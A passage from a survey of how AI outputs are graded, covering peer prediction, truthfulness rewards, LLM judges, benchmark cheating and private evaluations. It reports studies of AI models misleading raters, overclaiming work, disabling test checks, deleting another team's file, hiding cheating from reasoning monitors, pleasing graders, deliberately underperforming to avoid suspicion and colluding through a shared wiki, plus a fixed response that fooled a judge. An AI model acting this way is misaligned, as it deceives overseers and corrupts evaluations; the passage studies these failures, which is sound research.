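A metric can also pass such tests because it is insensitive. Random scores would pass nearly all of them, since manipulating the text would seldom change the average score significantly. TVD-MI failed to penalise 15 of 37 deliberate degradations. One of the 15, which removed every other sentence from medical answers and had a model fill the gaps using only the remaining text, raised TVD-MI by 0.19 standard deviations. TVD-MI's rank correlations with human ratings of quality were between 0.04 and 0.29 on four datasets, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the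 LLM judges.

Xu and colleagues got better results by splitting the reference text into separate claims. The critic checks whether the text under evaluation supports each claim. The score is the share of supported claims in the matching reference, minus the share in a reference for an unrelated task. For example, a summary that supports six of the eight claims in the matching reference and none in the unrelated one scores 0.75. Generic filler adds little to the score because it tends to support both references equally.

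Again, no tested manipulation significantly raised the score. This version missed only three of the 37 degradations, all fluent texts that a model had written from limited information, such as a question or the opening of an article. It penalised reversed verdicts in all three collections of reviews. Its scores correlated with human ratings more strongly than those of ordinary TVD-MI on three of the four datasets, but less strongly than those of the best judges on all four.

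Xu and colleagues chose all these manipulations in advance. They did not test an adversary who keeps searching for changes that raise the score. Training a model on the score would amount to such a search.

### Copying more of the source

In the first version of their paper, Robertson and Koyejo claimed that participants who game the score by distorting their reports reduce both the shared information and the quality of their work. In the later version, they treat the link to quality as an experimental finding and exclude participants who pad their reports with detail from the source.

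This exclusion is important for summarisation. A summariser's signal includes the whole article, so an honest report, as peer prediction defines it, would be a copy of the article. A good summary leaves things out, so it counts as an altered report under the data processing inequality, which guarantees only that the summary can't share more information than the full copy.

Claim-by-claim scoring has the same problem. Suppose an article contains ten facts and the reference summary states four of them. A careful summariser also chooses four, and three match the reference. If neither this summary nor a copy of the whole article supports any claim in the unrelated reference, the summary scores 0.75 and the copy scores 1, because the copy supports all four claims. Adding false statements to the copy wouldn't lower its score unless they contradicted one of the four claims or made the critic less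 confident in one, because the critic doesn't check the candidate's other statements.

Robertson and Koyejo create a similar incentive by instructing their critic to look for specific shared details that texts from different sources would be unlikely to have in common. Faithful machine summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged 106 words, while the human references in that collection averaged 43. The extra detail may partly explain why the machine summaries scored higher. It can't fully explain the TVD-MI scores, which had only weak correlations with length, below 0.4. The researchers came closest to testing added overlap with the attack that inserted patterns derived from the context. Of the four attacks, it raised TVD-MI the most, by 11%, and it raised GPPM by 96%.

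A strict word limit would make copying harder, because each added detail would displace another. The summariser would then do best to include the details other summarisers are most likely to mention. This helps readers if the others choose what matters most, but not if everyone settles on the details that are easiest to find.

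## Can peer prediction train a model to be truthful?

A developer can also use a score for shared information as a training reward. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests whether such a reward makes a language model more truthful when nobody can check its answers. The method needs no answer key, and the model that calculates the reward can be much weaker than the model being trained.

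### How the reward works

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the *source*, another is the *target*, and a separate model is the *expert*. The expert forecasts the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once with it. The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P is the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact words. GEM uses the same difference to compare finished texts. Each participant takes a turn as source for every target and every expert, and its rewards add up to its score.

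Before forecasting, the expert sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions, which show how the two tend to respond. The answers include several hundred words of reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does. The method can also reward experts for accurate forecasts with a log score, but Qiu and colleagues did not need this in their experiments.

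In slides for a conference talk, Qiu and colleagues explained the idea with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, a US college entrance test. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, how many turns does it make? The correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 probably won't guess that anyone says 4. The better-informed person can therefore predict the less-informed person's answer, but not the other way round.

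### What the theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related. Everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The proof uses the data processing inequality and the fact that the log score is proper.

If the two summarisers whose verdicts agree 80% of the time are both honest, each expects to earn 0.193 per article. If only one reverses every verdict, its expected reward falls to −0.64, because the expert takes the verdicts at face value. If both reverse every verdict, each again expects to earn 0.193, so this guarantee covers one summariser deviating alone but not both deviating together.

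Always writing "good" scores zero in the theorem, because an expert that accounts for this strategy can forecast "good" without seeing the source's verdict. If the expert didn't adapt, each match would score 0.47. In the experiments, the expert was a fixed model whose only information about the participants' habits came from the three examples.

The second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs. It assumes instead that the participants' and experts' beliefs are independent draws from one distribution. It also limits how strongly one answer can predict another (I₀) and how far two sets of beliefs can differ (L₀). With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by being the only one to depart from honesty, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

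16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ + L₀ is 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a question with four options needs about 720 participants and 720 experts. If the answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives roughly 800,000 of each. One step of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, so the true requirement may be higher. Smaller groups may still work in practice, but the theorem says nothing about the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

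Neither theorem shows that training will lead to honesty. Gradient training raises the reward through small changes to the model's current behavior, so a group that starts out deceptive may settle on a deceptive equilibrium. Copies of one model that train together also change together, and at an equilibrium they could still gain from a joint change.

### Recovering from training in deception

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to one question, and the training made the model more likely to favor the highest-scoring one.

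Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as each participant. The full collection had 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, and the answer key served only to measure accuracy.

This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on an LLM judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

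However, three of the four participants were honest, so even a score that merely favoured the majority would usually have picked an honest answer. The experiment also used pairs fixed in advance, so the model could not keep searching for answers that exploited the expert. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it may restore truthfulness but not improve on it. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

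### Small experts and large deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. In each test, the participants were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some copies were told to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

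The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert depends more on the source. Suppose a strong expert gives the target's answer a 90% probability unaided. An honest source might raise this to 95% and a deceptive one might lower it to 85%, so the rewards are 0.05 and −0.06. A weak expert might start at 25%, with the honest source raising this to 80% and the deceptive one lowering it to 5%. The rewards are then 1.16 and −1.61, which makes the deception much easier to detect.

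If honest answers were more alike, the score might only measure similarity to the majority. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and found a similar pattern. They found it again with a model that had learned through ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people.

The advantage of small experts was inconsistent. In another test, one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion.

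Spotting an instruction to deceive is also different from spotting a wrong answer. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
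| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable tend to be low even for a good score. That can explain the small correlations, but not why two of the peer-prediction results are negative. One possible reason is that a larger expert can already predict the answers to easy questions, which participants usually get right, so a correct source adds little. On hard questions, a wrong answer may help the expert predict that someone else will make the same mistake.

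With the wrong expert, the reward would favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the developer still needs some ground truth.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. These averages appear to cover three models in each of the 85 subjects, so some of the figures may rest on few data points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher in scientific subjects because participants' beliefs differ less there. The method did well in mathematics, where developers can often check answers another way.

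### When half the group is deceptive

Suppose four summarisers have impressions that agree 80% of the time, and some of the summarisers reverse every verdict. If the expert takes all verdicts at face value, the average rewards are as follows.

| Number who reverse their verdicts | Honest summariser | Summariser who reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.64 | −0.08 |

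With three deceivers, the one honest summariser would gain by joining them.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. With the smaller expert, switching from honesty to deception generally lowered a participant's score, whatever the others did.

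The theorems don't cover collusion. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and varied to make collusion harder, but they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

Adding more copies of the same model may make collusion worse. *More than Independent* (2026) describes a game in which copies of a language model could pass quiz answers through a shared wiki by guessing the same page titles. The rules forbade sharing, and nobody told the models that the other players were copies. The average collusion rate across five models rose from 17% in pairs to 56% in groups of 128. Groups that mixed different models colluded less than the average of the single-model groups for those models. Human graders can also coordinate on an easy signal, but they usually have to find one first, whereas copies of a model already tend to make the same choices.

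### Errors that models share

Participants can earn a high reward for a falsehood without colluding or lying. The theorems define honesty as reporting one's private answer, so if every model has learned the same misconception, they can all report it honestly and receive the full reward.

A correct answer can even earn less than a mistaken one if the expert underestimates how common the mistake is. In the circle puzzle, suppose one participant works out the correct answer, 4, and each of the others has a 90% chance of saying 3. After seeing a 3, the expert forecasts another 3 with 97% probability. If the expert correctly lowers the forecast of 3 to 90% after seeing a 4, an honest 4 earns 0.05 more on average than a false 3. But if the expert treats the 4 as a sign that others will also say 4, and lowers the forecast of 3 to 40%, the honest answer earns 0.50 less on average.

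Peer prediction may also fail to reward knowledge that only one participant has, because that knowledge doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. This is a problem for supervising a model that knows much more than its peers, which is one of the method's main intended uses.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models. When several got a mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models also predicted each other's answers better than they predicted the truth. Some pairs agreed more often than chance even when choosing between four letters after reading a random string, so shared knowledge wasn't the only cause of their agreement.

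*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different companies make similar errors. On 568 forecasting questions, the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a large group. If each pair of n models has an error correlation of ρ, the group provides about as much information as

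n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Copies of one model are worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), their average correlation was 0.68, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. For copies of a Llama model it was 0.59. If the four Llama copies in Qiu and colleagues' training experiment were equally correlated, they would also be worth only about 1.4.

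The second theorem assumes that beliefs are drawn independently. Adding copies of a model doesn't supply independent draws, so the theorem gives little protection to a large group of similar models. Even a group that meets the theorem's conditions can honestly agree on something false.

Measuring this dependence is partly a matter of judgement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them. But peer prediction gives the same reward for a shared mistake whether it comes from common training data or a hard question.

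Agreement can still be useful when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across different models can select correct answers better than reward models trained to check each step of the reasoning. But no measure of agreement can detect the cases where all the models give the same wrong answer, which the paper calls the "shared-error floor".

### Other rewards based on peers

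The simplest peer-based method rewards a model for giving the most common answer among its own samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that training this way makes the model converge on its initially most likely answer, whether or not it is right. A model that says 3 in 60% of attempts at the circle puzzle and 4 in the rest would learn to say 3 every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

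Majority voting can still improve a model overall. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that it can have much the same effect as training on verified answers, because the harm from errors depends on whether those in a batch of questions push the model in the same direction.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several different models judge whether another model's answers are correct, and a judge that always gives the same verdict gets no reward. For each pair of judges, the method tabulates how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Suppose two judges both say "correct" four times, both say "incorrect" four times, and disagree once in each direction. The determinant of this table is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one judge always says "correct", the determinant is 0. The reward multiplies the determinants from two separate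 sets of questions, so a judge that reverses every verdict gets the same reward, since (−15) × (−15) equals 15 × 15.

Chen and colleagues adjust how the judges report without retraining the underlying models. They report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods. They also prove that the judges' behaviour converges to honesty, but only when it is restricted to a region around a reference strategy such as honest reporting. The model that answers the questions is rewarded for agreeing with the judges' majority, so it would still be rewarded for repeating a mistake that most judges share.

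In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses, each containing an answer and a forecast of how people would answer. They rewarded both surprisingly common answers and accurate forecasts.

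With SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also trained the same model with other rewards, with one training run for each.

| Training method | Change in share of altered answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 |
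| Peer Truth Serum | −15 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 |
| Robust version with a fixed total payment | 0 |
| Reward for correct answers, using an answer key | −18 |
| Imitating correct answers, using an answer key | −23 |

The strength of the theoretical guarantee did not predict the result. The robust version makes honesty strictly the best strategy in any group of three or more if the others are honest, yet neither robust version helped. The Peer Truth Serum has the weakest guarantee of the four peer-based rewards but worked nearly as well as the best. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving larger rewards for rarer answers made the difference, but they note that the robust rewards were also noisier.

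When the researchers removed the reward for accurate forecasts, the model collapsed and gave the same answer to every question. Rewarding only the forecasts reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, even though the forecast reward doesn't depend on the answer. The theory doesn't explain why. Of four other models tested on the true-or-false questions, only Phi-3 clearly improved, and only with one of two prompts. Phi-3 also collapsed later in training, so the researchers used the answer key to select an earlier version.

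Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, an honest answer has a higher expected reward than a sycophantic one, but they explicitly do not claim that this makes training converge on honesty. If every response gives the same answer and forecasts it with certainty, every reward is zero, so training has no signal to move the model away from that answer. The reward also favours what the model already believes, so they expect it to preserve a false belief.

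## Which ways of grading AI outputs leave gaming cheap?

Most developers grade AI outputs with human ratings, reward models trained on those ratings, LLM judges or automatic tests. None of these methods scores a forecast against an outcome or rewards shared information, so the guarantees behind proper scoring rules and peer prediction don't apply to them. How much a model loses by gaming them depends on how much of the work the grader sees and what happens if the model is caught.

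### Convincing a human rater

A model can raise its human ratings by making wrong answers look right whenever checking an answer takes longer than the rater has. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model on ratings. Raters had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

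People who judge AI agents by their reports face a similar problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs (roughly half of all runs) it didn't tell the user. When agents overclaimed, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. Someone who reads only the report has no reason to mark it down, so an agent can save effort by skipping files without lowering its score. The experiment doesn't show whether training on ratings caused the habit.

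No theorem makes persuasion costly. Developers rely instead on a brake, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe in their survey of the field. Training maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model),

so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

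Suppose a model initially gives a correct answer 50% of the time, an obviously wrong one 45% of the time and a convincing wrong one 5% of the time. Raters approve of 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the convincing wrong ones. With β = 0.1, the trained model is correct 78% of the time and convincingly wrong 21% of the time. With β = 0.02, it is correct only 6% of the time and convincingly wrong 94% of the time. Yet average approval rises from 82% to 89%, and the developer can see only approval. The bound for correlated metrics by Liu, Sun and Zheng wouldn't help much here, because using it requires knowing how strongly approval correlates with correctness.

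### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is cheaper than a human rater, and someone trying to game it can test responses on it as often as they like. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote one fixed response that answered no question and submitted it for every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a reference answer. The response confused the judge about what it was comparing and achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length.

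That attack took careful design, but tests by Xu and colleagues showed that ordinary rewording and padding also work. These changes mostly harm the evaluator. A good answer stays about as useful when padded, but a developer comparing two models can no longer tell whether the higher-rated one is better or only wordier.

Training on a judge's ratings makes this worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the model then learns to satisfy another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of judges offers only limited protection because the judges' errors tend to be correlated.

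LLM judges do better when asked a narrower question than "how good is this?". Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (*EvilGenie*, 2025) built a set of programming tasks on which cheating was easy and compared three ways to detect it: an LLM judge, tests hidden from the model, and an alert when the model edited the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. One likely reason is that a program can fail a hidden test because of an ordinary bug, so failure is weak evidence of cheating. Still, a developer who used the judge's verdict as a training penalty would reward cheating that is too ambiguous for the judge to flag.

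### Automatic tests

Persuasive writing doesn't help a model when a program checks its final answer or runs its code. But an automatic test usually checks only the result, and a model with tools can reach that result in ways the designer didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman divide these into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. They searched their centre's past evaluation logs for successes that came from cheating.

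| Benchmark | What the model did | Type | Share of logs (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Found answers on the internet | Contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Found newer versions of the code | Contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

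The two types affect quality differently. A model that disables a check leaves the software broken. Copying the official repair from a newer version does fix the software, so its user loses nothing, but the score is then misleading evidence that the model could also repair software nobody has fixed yet.

Later audits found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Hamin and Edelman counted cheating as a share of all logs, including failures. Counted that way, Kouremetis's figure is 15.4% (41.5% − 26.1%), about fifty times their 0.3% for Cybench. The gap may be due partly to the choice of models and tools, and partly to how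 carefully each team looked, since the 0.3% is only a minimum. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold.

An evaluator who can't easily prove that a particular pass was honest can instead set tasks that can only be passed by cheating. In its background to the same work, NIST, the US standards agency, describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic created. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. NIST also describes a test by the company Scale AI, in which blocking access to a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

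The newest results vary widely between models. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The test has 25 scenarios, and "cheating" includes overstepping limits as well as tampering with scores. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A test that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

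Developers can evidently train models that seldom cheat, but a low cheating rate doesn't show that the scoring scheme makes cheating hard. If the same test would pass a cheating answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating is still easy, and only the model's dispositions prevent it. Further training could change those dispositions. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, with the highest rate in a DeepSeek model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. A closely related DeepSeek model without that training cheated much less on the same tasks.

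### How often must an auditor look?

Spot checks can make cheating costly here as they do in peer grading. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a failure 0, and a model tries to solve each task honestly before deciding whether to cheat. If the honest attempt fails, the model has nothing left to lose. Let p be the chance that an auditor inspects the run and catches the cheat, and let F be the number of points deducted if that happens. Cheating then has an expected score of

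(1 − p) − pF,

which is negative only if p is greater than 1/(1 + F). If the auditor merely changes a cheated pass to a failure, F is 0, and cheating pays unless the auditor catches every case. A deduction of 3 points lowers the required rate to 25%, and a deduction of 9 points lowers it to 10%. Large deductions have their own drawback, which is that they make false accusations expensive.

On this account, models should cheat mainly where honest attempts fail. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found this pattern when it tested models on programming problems they had never seen, in an environment closed off so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for an answer, first in the project's history and then in more obscure parts of the system. These searches clustered on the hardest problems. They could not succeed, so they didn't distort the scores, but the models lost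 only time by trying. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments where the answers did leak.

The models in Kouremetis's tests responded to the request as well as to the expected score. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The calculation above predicts no change, because automatic failure is a deduction of zero in the formula. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. Those that continued relied less on searching the web and more on probing the test system, which may be harder to spot.

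According to *why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task also depends partly on whether it believes anyone is overseeing it, how capable it thinks the grader is, and whether it expects points for partial success. The last factor can be interpreted as giving the model something to lose by cheating. If an honest but incomplete solution earns 0.4 points, the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls from 1/(1 + F) to 0.6/(1 + F), or from 25% to 15% when F = 3.

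### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention in it that they are about to take a shortcut. This makes an auditor's job much easier. Training the model against such passages penalizes the mention of the shortcut, and the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a measurement of this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During training, the frequency of terms related to cheating fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. But features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from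 11.2% to 36.4%.

If cheating rose in proportion to those features, the cheating the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the cheating it did mention fell by only about a tenth. In terms of the audit formula, an auditor who relied on the model's written reasoning could have caught at most 89% of cases at the start and 64% at the end.

In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

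So this form of grading does the opposite of what a designer wants. The manipulation has no downside for the model, raises its reward, leaves the work as bad as before, and removes the evidence an honest audit would need.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

All the gaming described so far could come from separate bad habits, such as padding answers or searching for solutions. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing that. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model is indistinguishable from one whose goal is to do the task well.

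Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and those for the other copy swapped these preferences. They then tested both copies in a situation where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

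| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference matters more than the level of honesty, since all the documents discuss honesty and may have made the models more honest overall. A model that followed its developer's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern in both rows, because the developer's leadership preferred honesty exactly when the grader didn't.

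Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so it had not just become more responsive to documents in general. In a separate experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

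Auditors can't rely on such models to disclose what they are doing. On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A model that lowers its score this way can escape auditors who investigate only the top results.

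Whether a model that tries only to please its grader is dangerous depends on the grader. The theorems about proper scoring rules and peer prediction assume a participant who cares only about the expected score, and such a model fits that assumption unusually well. It would report its true beliefs if graded with a Brier score, but would look for the easiest way to get a high mark if graded by human ratings or a test with loopholes. When nobody is grading, neither kind of scheme gives it a reason to behave in any particular way.

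Researchers are only beginning to develop a theory of when training produces this trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen grader-pleasing because it scores well in many environments. They also doubt that adding more kinds of tasks, a common remedy for narrow gaming, would be enough to remove it, since a model good at pleasing its graders may score as well on the new tasks as one that does what its developers intend.

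### Tests that the developer cannot predict

Once a benchmark is well known, developers also have a commercial reason to train for it, and its questions end up in training data. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer who knows which kinds of task the test contains can still train for those and neglect everything else.

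Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model this as a game. An evaluator has tests for some of the tasks that matter to society. A developer, who may know of other tasks, chooses how to train a model to get the highest published score. The benefit to society is the model's average performance over all tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

Their first theorem is that if the evaluator publishes a fixed, incomplete set of tasks, there is always some case in which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. This is a worst-case result, so a fixed test may do no harm if training on the published tasks also improves performance on the missing ones.

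The proposed remedy is to keep the tasks private, draw one at random after the model is finished, and publish the model's score on it. The developer's best strategy is then to maximise average performance across all tasks, weighted by how likely each one seems to be drawn.

For example, suppose coding, mathematics and Swahili matter equally, and performance on each is the square root of the share of effort the developer puts into it. The evaluator has tests only for coding and mathematics.

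| What the developer expects | Effort spent on Swahili | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| A published test of coding and mathematics | 0% | 0.47 |
| A private test, with all three equally likely | 33% | 0.58 |
| The same, after seeing three coding and three mathematics tests | 3% | 0.52 |
| A private test that certainly excludes Swahili | 0% | 0.47 |

In the second row, the developer works on Swahili because it mistakenly believes the evaluator might test it. Given that belief, it expects that gaming the metric by dropping Swahili from training would lower its score from 0.58 to 0.47. But the evaluator has no way to test Swahili, so dropping it would actually have scored 0.71, whichever test came up.

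The general guarantee has the same weakness. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4B × TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the tasks' true importance and the developer's expectations, and B is the largest gap in performance that two models can have on any task. If the developer's expectations match what matters to society, the loss is zero. But the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the bound is of no use once the distance is more than a quarter. It also depends on beliefs that an evaluator can't observe.

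Each published result gives the developer a better idea of what the evaluator tends to test. After m observed tasks out of |F| possible ones, the bound on the loss becomes 4B × m/(m + |F|). In the example, six observations among three possible tasks move the developer two-thirds of the way towards expecting only what has already appeared. This formula holds only if the developer's initial beliefs carry as much weight as |F| observations. The theorem as written gives them the weight of only one observation, so a single observed task would move the developer halfway, and leakage would be much faster.

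Evaluators could slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but a score based on one task depends mostly on luck. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number of tasks when noise and misdirected training count equally. If there are 10,000 possible tasks, scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the evaluator can correct a tenth of the test's bias in each round, the best number is about six. The standard error is then about 8 points, enough that a leaderboard's order would often change by chance.

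Correcting the bias rescues the scheme in the long run. Learning what the evaluator tests is harmful only if the tests misrepresent what matters, so an evaluator who keeps finding gaps, for instance through users' complaints, and filling them leaves the developer less to exploit. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds, using skills inferred from 48 models' answers to a large multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator initially knew about four of the eight skills. Without correction, the loss kept growing. With a correction rate of 10% or 20%, it peaked and then declined. The simulated developer follows the theory's assumptions, so the result confirms the reasoning more than it predicts how real companies will behave.

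In practice, correction is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. Their simulations gave the worst results when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated them slowly, which is common among public benchmarks.

Random selection also doesn't stop a model from cheating during the test. The model may still be able to tamper with a secret task's scoring program, so an evaluator needs secure environments and audits too. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that those are adequate. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including checks for leaks and any hidden requirements in the tests. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks reduce public accountability. An evaluator could release tasks after retiring them, but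 developers would learn from each release what sort of task to expect next.

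## Do debate and proof checking make a false answer cost more than a true one?

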